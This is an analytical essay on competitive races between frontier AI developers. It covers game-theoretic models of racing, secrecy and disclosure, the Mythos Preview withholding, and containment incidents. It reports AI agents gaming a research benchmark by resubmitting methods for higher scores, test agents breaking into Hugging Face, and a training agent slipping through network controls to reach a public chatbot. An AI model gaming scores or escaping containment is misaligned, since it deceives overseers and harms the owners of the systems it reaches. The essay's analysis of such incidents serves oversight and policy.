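When capabilities are public, extra teams increase the danger because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and the enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowing capabilities can also increase the danger. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, two teams with an enmity of 1 take full precautions when neither knows any team's capability, including its own, but the chance of disaster is 42 percent when both teams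 know both capabilities.

Critics of racing most fear that a team that is behind will hire more researchers or buy more chips to catch up. The model leaves out this reaction, though it does let the team cut its safety.

### A race for a commercial prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the 18-month scenario from Gan's earlier work and lets companies choose how fast to improve their models. Three companies each use 5 percent of their computing power for safety research. They choose how much to use for capability research and serve customers with the rest.

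A catastrophe at any of the companies ruins all three. Otherwise, every company keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as that business. Finishing a year before two evenly matched rivals raises a company's chance of winning leadership from one in three to 55 percent.

As in the earlier work, delay allows more safety research but prolongs exposure to the models already in use. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the *value of a month*, or V. In the main case, V is higher when companies go faster. Racing companies keep speeding up until

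V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much they prefer to be paid sooner. The parameter κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain.

The condition comes from comparing what a company gains and loses by finishing a month earlier. Its own models account for one Nth of the total danger, so finishing earlier increases that danger by V/N. The company gains r from being paid sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. It stops speeding up when the loss equals the combined gains, and multiplying both sides by N gives the condition.

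Under a common rule, all the companies would finish a month earlier together. The danger would increase by the whole of V, and nobody's odds would improve. The only gain would be r, so the best pace for the companies as a group is the one at which

V = r

In the main case, r is 0.25 percent a month. With three racing companies, Nr is 0.75 percent and the prize adds 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3 percent a month. A racing company therefore rejects another month of delay unless that month removes at least 33 times as much danger as the common rule requires.

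| Scenario | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 75% |
| One company slows to the common rule's pace and two respond | 0.06% and 35% | 57% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Three companies race with 25% of computing power for safety | 75% | 53.6% |

Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months instead of 18. The rule is close to a pause, although the companies still make some progress because their supply of chips keeps growing. It also serves only the companies' joint profits. Gan leaves out what the public would lose in a catastrophe and what it would gain from having better AI sooner.

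### When one company holds back

If one company alone adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of this reduction comes from the company's own restraint. By Gan's formula for total danger, the chance would have fallen to about 61 percent if the rivals had not reacted, so their reaction accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

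When one competitor is nearly out of the race, its rivals have conflicting incentives. Each is more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But each is also closer to an even chance of winning, where a little extra speed changes the odds most. For small changes of pace by companies that start out level, the incentive for caution is stronger only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a company's ordinary business, where N is the number of companies. With three companies, the threshold is 3, exactly the value Gan assumed, so a small act of restraint would leave the rivals' pace unchanged.

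The same condition applies when a company speeds up. Its rivals speed up too if the prize is worth more than the threshold, and slow down if it is worth less. With two companies, the rival always speeds up, but with six, rivals do so only if the prize is worth more than 24 times a company's ordinary business. In the model, then, whether a leader's progress speeds up its rivals depends on how valuable they think the prize is and how many serious competitors they have.

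A voluntary agreement among all three companies would not last either, because each would gain by breaking it. At the common rule's pace, finishing a month sooner adds only 0.25 percent to the danger, far below the 8.3 percent at which a racing company would stop speeding up.

### More safety research, faster racing

Requiring every company to do more safety research also helps less than one might expect. If the share for safety rises from 5 to 25 percent, racing companies increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. With the same amount of safety research under a common rule, the chance would be 4.1 percent. The extra safety research makes speed less dangerous but leaves winning as attractive as before, so the companies go faster, which cancels part of the protection.

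The companies also speed up if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent, instead of the 63 percent it would reach if nobody changed pace.

The effect is probably weaker in reality. Companies that use 25 percent of their computing power for safety and 75 percent for capability have none left for customers. Gan's model ignores what companies earn along the way, but real companies need that income. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting every company's capability research to 5 percent would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, even without the extra safety research.

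Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. Even if Congress made it law, each company would still gain as much as before from going faster. The audits could reduce the danger by leading companies to do more or better safety research, but only to the limited extent described above. Gan did not model how well the audits would work. If a poor audit result could delay a release, the Accord might affect speed.

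### What if companies published everything?

Gan finds that companies would slow to the common rule's pace if they all published their capability findings completely and immediately. No company could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve anyone's odds of winning the prize. One company's extra research would bring progress forward a little for everyone and increase the shared danger in the same proportion. Each company's trade-off between the danger and the benefit of finishing sooner would therefore be the same as the one behind the common rule, so each would stop at V = r.

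This seems to conflict with the break-even condition, in which the spread of capability tends to lower the global ratio. But the six-developer example takes A's advance as given, while Gan asks whether A would still hurry to make the advance if it couldn't keep any of the advantage.

In practice, publication falls short of this ideal. Companies keep some research private, and those that publish late have a head start until they do, so they still have some reason to race. Foreign competitors can also use what American companies publish, a complication that Gan leaves out. If competitors take several months to catch up, the leaders still have a head start worth racing for, and their capability gains spread anyway.

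The AI Futures Project would use the same incentive on a smaller scale. Its proposal would require companies to publish the results of their required safety research and nearly all the code. A company that used the computing power meant for that research to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

### The number of competitors

In Gan's model, two racing companies use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Adding a third company raises these figures to 50 and 75 percent, and adding a fourth raises them to 95 and 81 percent. With more competitors, each company can take the prize from more rivals and is responsible for a smaller part of the danger.

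This affects whether a safety-focused company should enter the race. If it joined two others and behaved as they did, the chance of catastrophe would rise by 22 percentage points. Its greater care would have to offset that increase. In the main case, Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of companies. If each newcomer instead adds its own danger, companies may not race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

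*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, also finds that adding firms makes the race riskier, even though it divides a fixed pool of resources among them. Gan instead gives each new company its own computing power. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

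In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has more to spend on safety. A government that restricted chips could therefore make a race between two or three firms more dangerous.

The two models differ on how rivals respond to restraint. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms may be better off. In Gan's main case, rivals ignore a small commitment and respond only modestly to a drastic one. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

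### How much depends on the assumptions

The AI Futures Project offered the 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe "for the sake of example". It also guessed that a strict safety regime could reduce the chance to about 40 percent, and Gan used this guess to set how productive safety research is. Gan then assumed, rather than predicted, that racing companies use half of their computing power for capability research, and calculated how much a head start must be worth to make them do so. Gan also assumed the size of the prize, the discount rate, the share for safety research and a doubling of computing power every six months.

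Gan also considers a lower hazard, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule would reduce that chance to 3.8 percent. Racing companies would still go much faster than the rule allows, but they would accept another month of delay if it removed 6.9 times as much danger as the rule requires, compared with 33 times at the higher hazard.

The prize also matters less when the hazard is lower. When the chance at full speed is 75 percent, making the prize independent of speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39 percent if companies already count all the danger their own research creates. The average is 65 percent. With the lower hazard, the average is 44 percent, so the companies' disregard for the danger they impose on one another explains more of the gap than the prize does.

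If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model no longer fits its own assumptions, because companies would use more than half of their computing power for capability research even if speed didn't affect the prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. But those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, and Gan expects the right figure for the model to be higher.

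Gan acknowledges several other limits. The model leaves out companies' income from customers and any speedup in safety research from having more chips. Each company also chooses a pace at the start and keeps it, so none can react when a rival pulls ahead.

### Companies that watch each other

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Their behaviour depends on λ, which summarises how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. The firms can sustain a slowdown from level positions only if

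λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium when

λ > (1 − g)α

Here α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the top speed of development. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

Between the limits, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. In one example with λ = 0.9, a firm with a small lead slows down to let its rival catch up. If the rival then slows down too, both do better than they would by racing. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns only about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. But a leader that is sure its rival will keep racing has no reason to slow down.

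Even when the firms cooperate, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader may wait. If capability is already too far ahead of safety, the leader doesn't wait, because it would lose too much by pausing for as long as necessary. Restraint is therefore easier to achieve early and when firms can't hide their progress.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that when both sides share the risk of catastrophe, the risk cancels out of the decision about when to move, and fear of coming second drives the race. That makes sense if the catastrophe is equally likely whatever either side does. But a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make catastrophe less likely by slowing down, so the risk still affects its decision.

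### An experiment on falling behind

In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offered some evidence of how people behave in a race. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The chance of losing everything was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always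 chosen unsafe development, and proportionally lower for one who had chosen it less often.

Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose unsafe development about as often in the 90 percent group as in the 60 percent group, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The other findings come from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to find patterns that are due to chance.

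Participants tended to copy their opponents. When the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a participant would choose it were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In another analysis, which the researchers had planned in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it lost significance when the model excluded participants' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After participants had chosen unsafe development themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely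 to choose it again.

If real companies behave like the participants, a leader's visible carelessness may affect its rivals more than the size of its lead does. But the participants' risks threatened only their own winnings, while a company that takes a catastrophic risk also endangers its rivals. That danger might make the rivals either more cautious or more desperate to finish first.

### What evidence from real companies would settle

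To find out whether a leader's progress speeds up its rivals, researchers would need to know whether the rivals moved computing power or staff to capability research, or shortened safety testing, soon after the leader's advance became known. Better models from a rival would not be enough evidence, because the rival may have copied something or finished work it had already started.

Even a shift like that could be a coincidence, since companies plan large training runs and chip purchases in advance. But if rivals repeatedly changed their plans after unexpectedly strong models and not after models that met expectations, the leader's progress would be the likely cause. Google's alarm over ChatGPT fits this pattern, but ChatGPT also showed how many people wanted a chatbot, so Google might have reacted to the size of the market even if OpenAI's lead had been small.

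The AI Futures Project has proposed auditors who would check how each company divides its computing power, and these checks would provide much of the necessary data. Dated budgets and board papers could help explain changes in that division. If they showed that a board approved more chips for capability research because a competitor had pulled ahead, that would be direct evidence of a reaction.

Public statements are weaker evidence. When Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for improving AI capabilities more slowly, Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. But the three men could support the idea without slowing down. Amodei also had something to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself.

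Companies may also slow down in response to the same event rather than to one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Altman, the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause training. In July, after the breach, Altman said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. Amodei didn't make his call until September, so any later slowdown at OpenAI could be a response to the breach rather than to Amodei's call.

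Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is a better test, because it has a known date and competitors can respond to it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published two days after the announcement, says that OpenAI also wanted to pace development. A shift of computing power away from capability research at OpenAI and Google would now support the claim that one company's commitment can slow the others. A shift towards it would support Karnofsky's warning that rivals will treat a pause as an opportunity.

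If nothing changes during the delay, the test will be inconclusive. In Gan's main case, rivals respond to drastic restraint but not to a small act of restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower keeps racing while the leader waits, even if it will slow down later. A rival's behavior after it catches up would be more informative.

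## Capability gains kept inside one developer

Competitors can react only to progress they know about or suspect, and a developer may use a new model for weeks or months before telling anyone. If the developer starts at or above the global ratio, a private gain that improves its own ratio also improves the global one, as long as the gain doesn't spread and nobody reacts. Secrecy makes it harder for the gain to spread, but its effect on competitors is less predictable. A model can also do damage even if its developer never releases it.

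### Letting a private model do safety research

A developer that keeps its strongest model to itself can still use it for safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI does such work. At Anthropic, they had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. Teams of five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked its scores on several safety tests, and tried again.

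For every fault, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the people. But the comparison favored the agents, because each person had at most eight hours and couldn't test or revise an idea, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4 percent of their attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

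A second experiment was closer to what a frontier developer would want to do. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

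These results are evidence that AI can do some kinds of safety research cheaply, but weaker evidence that a developer needs a secret lead to benefit, because the agents in the main experiment ran on a model that Anthropic had already released. The method works only for faults that people know how to measure. Chen and colleagues worry that harder faults will show up only when agents work for days at a time, and that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A private model can speed up capability research too, so its effect on the developer's ratio depends on how the developer divides the model's time.

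Chen and colleagues published their code and tests, so other developers can use them. In the six-developer example, A's private advance raises the global ratio from 0.32 to 0.337. If A publishes only the safety work and each rival adopts half of it, the ratio rises to 0.409.

### How a private gain can backfire

If A keeps the safety work private as well, the harm may appear only later, when its rivals become more capable without the benefit of that work. Suppose each of the five rivals eventually gains 2 units of capability by its own efforts. Without A's safety work, the global ratio falls to 0.282. If each rival has adopted half of that work by then, the ratio is 0.343, which is still above its starting value.

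Secrecy doesn't prevent rumours either. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Competitors that hear only rumours may also overestimate how far behind they are. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) gives the example of the Manhattan Project. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Edward Teller privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. The United States continued partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

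A private gain can also spread through theft, employees changing jobs or the mere news that the model exists, although nobody can download an unreleased model or distil it through a public service.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a developer withholding a model because of what it could do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers' models to have similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to start work before then.

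Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were also partners. All four develop AI models, and Google is one of Anthropic's main rivals. They received the model for defensive security work, but they could also see how good it was.

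Anthropic hid very little about Mythos Preview's abilities. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article, reports that the company published a 244-page description of the model, the first it had published for a model it was not selling. The capability gain was therefore fully private only until the announcement, when Anthropic publicly described what the model could do while still withholding access from most people.

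Outside tests broadly supported Anthropic's claims. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was a step up at a time when AI was already improving rapidly at cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. On the combined score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

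Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But these organisations were spending far more on looking for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw. Its advantage may have been in telling real and serious flaws from false alarms, which saves people a lot of work.

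### What the delay bought, and for whom

The full restriction lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. At the same time, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity.

Defenders found far more flaws in those weeks than they fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and Anthropic said that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and repair them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a fix and that Anthropic expected the public to trust it without details. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Anthropic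 claimed 26,153 findings but had reported only roughly one in ten to the software's maintainers, and the ledger listed only 202 as fixed.

The ledger probably omits fixes that partners made to their own products, so the true number may be much higher. Still, the value of a head start for defenders depends on how many flaws they can repair before attackers catch up. A team of maintainers that can fix 20 flaws a month can fix about 40 during a nine-week delay, whether the AI has found 100 flaws or 10,000. Money and people for repairs might have helped more than a better tool for finding flaws.

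The partners gained most because they could search their own systems first. IAPS's policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limiting Mythos to "a few major technology companies". That undercounts the smaller organisations with access, but a hospital or small business without access could benefit only when a supplier fixed the software it used. These indirect benefits may be large, because many people depend on the same operating systems and browsers.

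Anthropic benefited too. It had time to develop safeguards and planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. It also received a lot of publicity, which Schneier called "a fantastic PR move", and it could use its strongest model for its own work while its competitors could not.

The delay might have lasted until about November 2026, when other developers would have matched Mythos Preview if they had merely kept to Epoch AI's trend. The confidence interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards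 were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. But before Mythos Preview did so in April, no model had defeated even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

Anthropic therefore ended the full restriction with perhaps two-thirds of its estimated lead remaining. The safeguards on Fable 5 could still preserve the rest by keeping the most dangerous abilities from attackers. On 6 October, Anthropic opened three levels of access with fewer restrictions for security professionals who qualify. Such safeguards help only until attackers can get a similar model without them. In October, the best open-weight model in cybersecurity was six to seven months behind the frontier, so its abilities were roughly those of the frontier when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders may have had about half a year in all before anyone could download a comparable model.

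### Unreleased models as a hazard

Withholding a model stops customers from using it to harm the public, but the model itself can still cause harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them internet access. The models hadn't technically escaped, but that matters little to the owners of the systems they accessed.

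OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with capability. It had paused some training for two weeks in August, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic, by contrast, had pointed to a 186-page risk report days earlier and said that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

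On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools. The pause lasted until 1 October. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, it was the company's second in three months.

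The incident also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's argument that the training was safe. According to IANS, the company's written safety case assumed that the model had no route to the live internet and that OpenAI's monitoring would catch any attempt that got through. The first assumption was false. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

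A developer's own ratio should therefore include its unreleased models, but for those models it should count only the safeguards that apply to them. Filters on customers' requests, for example, do nothing about an agent that gets out of a test environment. A company could spend heavily on safeguards for its public products and still have a much lower ratio for the models its researchers use. Competitors and regulators would have trouble noticing unless the company published accounts of its internal models, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

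OpenAI disclosed the failure, which gave other developers a reason to check their own networks. This kind of disclosure can make other developers safer without making them much more capable. But competitors also learn from it that the company has a powerful new model and has temporarily stopped working on it.

### What competitors learn from a warning

Ding models a developer that finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to warn the public. A warning helps defenders reduce the risk of an accident. But advanced developers are more likely to make such findings, so a competitor may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind and speed up. Developers with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if that happens, so they stay silent more often.

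In Ding's numerical example, the defenders' response to a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a competitor speeding up raises it by 4. When developers get a moderate reward for warning people, the competitor speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, so the average warning reduces the risk by 3 − 0.61 × 4, or about 0.6 percentage points. With a larger reward, more developers give warnings, but the competitor speeds up every time, so each warning raises the risk by 1 percentage point.

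In this example, a confidential channel reaches fewer defenders and lowers the risk by only 2 points, but adding it makes the total reduction in risk more than six times as large as with public warnings alone. Some advanced developers switch to it, and the competitor speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings. If the competitor sped up more often, all the advanced developers would report privately, and a public warning would no longer be a sign of progress.

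Ding also proves that if a developer gives warnings only to prevent an accident, those warnings must reduce the risk, because otherwise the developer would not be willing to provoke a competitor by giving them. This no longer has to be true when warnings also bring publicity, because a developer may then benefit from a warning that makes an accident more likely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suspected a motive of this kind when he described Anthropic's presentation of Mythos as "fear-based marketing".

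It is unclear whether the announcement sped up OpenAI. Ding notes that public records can't show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule. OpenAI expanded a programme that gave trusted security workers access to its models, but the programme had been running since February, and wider access for defenders is not the same as faster capability research. Ding's model also leaves out much of what Anthropic disclosed. The developer in it reveals only the danger, whereas Anthropic published test scores that let competitors see directly how good its AI model was.

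### Secrecy in models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that teams in a race may take fewer precautions when they know one another's capabilities. Emery and colleagues trace this result to two extreme assumptions: that the slightest advantage guarantees victory, and that only the winner's precautions matter. They build a model without these assumptions, in which two competitors choose between safety and performance, and luck also affects who wins.

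In this model, competitors that learn their capabilities are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. If a small lead almost guarantees victory, the second effect is stronger and secrecy is safer. If luck matters more, openness is often safer, because under secrecy a competitor doesn't know whether it is close enough for extra speed to matter and keeps taking risks. The race also becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter, partly because each side can rely on the other's efforts.

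Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity lasted well under a year, which suggests that small leads in AI are not yet decisive. Under the model, openness about capabilities is the better choice in that case. A lead might matter far more if AI began to improve itself quickly, and companies that expect this may already behave as if the race were decisive.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether secrecy makes it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace. They assume a firm's internal models stay hidden for a fixed time before it deploys them, so a firm can break an understanding to go slowly and get ahead before its rival notices. If safety advances at half the top speed of development and models stay hidden for six months, the firm that cheats is three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival finds out.

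Whether firms can sustain a slowdown depends on λ, the danger of racing ahead of safety, and on the delay before they see each other's progress. With the values used earlier (α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½), firms can't sustain a slowdown however short the delay if λ is below 0.5, and they can sustain one however long the delay if λ is at least 1. In between, there is a maximum delay. If the danger is constant once capability passes the safety threshold and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum of about 0.2 units of time at λ = 0.7 and 0.6 at λ = 0.9. Firms that are less afraid of a disaster therefore need to see each other's progress sooner. For example, an outside evaluator such as METR could work inside each company and report on its internal models.

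In January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both said that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study whether two such firms would stop, assuming that neither can start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before development goes too far. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may race until disaster occurs. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, continues and the danger grows.

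But better monitoring can at first make an early stop less likely when firms have only moderate trust that their rival would ever stop, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other to go first. Further improvement removes the problem. A partial improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than none, although the firms in this model can't slow down gradually or resume work as real companies can.

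Neither of these models requires firms to publish how they build their systems. Gan finds that publishing these methods completely and immediately would remove the incentive to race. But a competitor can verify that another company is going slowly without learning how to copy its systems.

### What to withhold and what to disclose

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to handle dangerous research findings. They had discovered weaknesses in cryptography and told the US government. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the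 public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The case for secrecy is strong here, because anyone who learns the details of an attack can use it, and replacing a widely used form of encryption can take years. But secrecy is reliable only if nobody else makes the same discovery. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If other developers' models are a few months behind, the people who maintain encryption need to hear about the weaknesses well before those models catch up.

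The arguments for secrecy and disclosure are often about different information:

| Information | Case for secrecy | Case for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training methods | Competitors and thieves gain capability and can leave out the safeguards | No developer could win a head start if all of them published everything at once |
| Details of unrepaired weaknesses | Attackers could use them immediately | Defenders can't repair what they don't know about |
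| The abilities of unreleased models | Competitors may speed up or cut corners | Competitors can check one another's restraint, and governments can prepare |
| Safety methods and failed safeguards | Some methods also add capability, and attackers may learn how to avoid detection | Other developers can adopt the methods and avoid the same failures |

The case for secrecy is strongest for weights and details of attacks, because an attacker can use them directly. Lessons about safety have the strongest case for disclosure. For example, a report that an agent escaped through a gap in a network could prevent another escape, and it does little to help a competitor build a better agent.

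The abilities of unreleased models are the hardest case. Competitors may speed up if they learn that one developer has a large lead, but without any information they can't trust one another to slow down. Confidential reports to governments, affected defenders or a shared auditor could reduce both problems. An auditor could confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how strong its best model was. The public would have to rely on the auditor, though, and Schneier's complaint about Glasswing shows how little people trust findings they can't examine. The auditor would also have to be independent of the companies, since a developer that gains from both secrecy and publicity is a poor judge of which the public needs.
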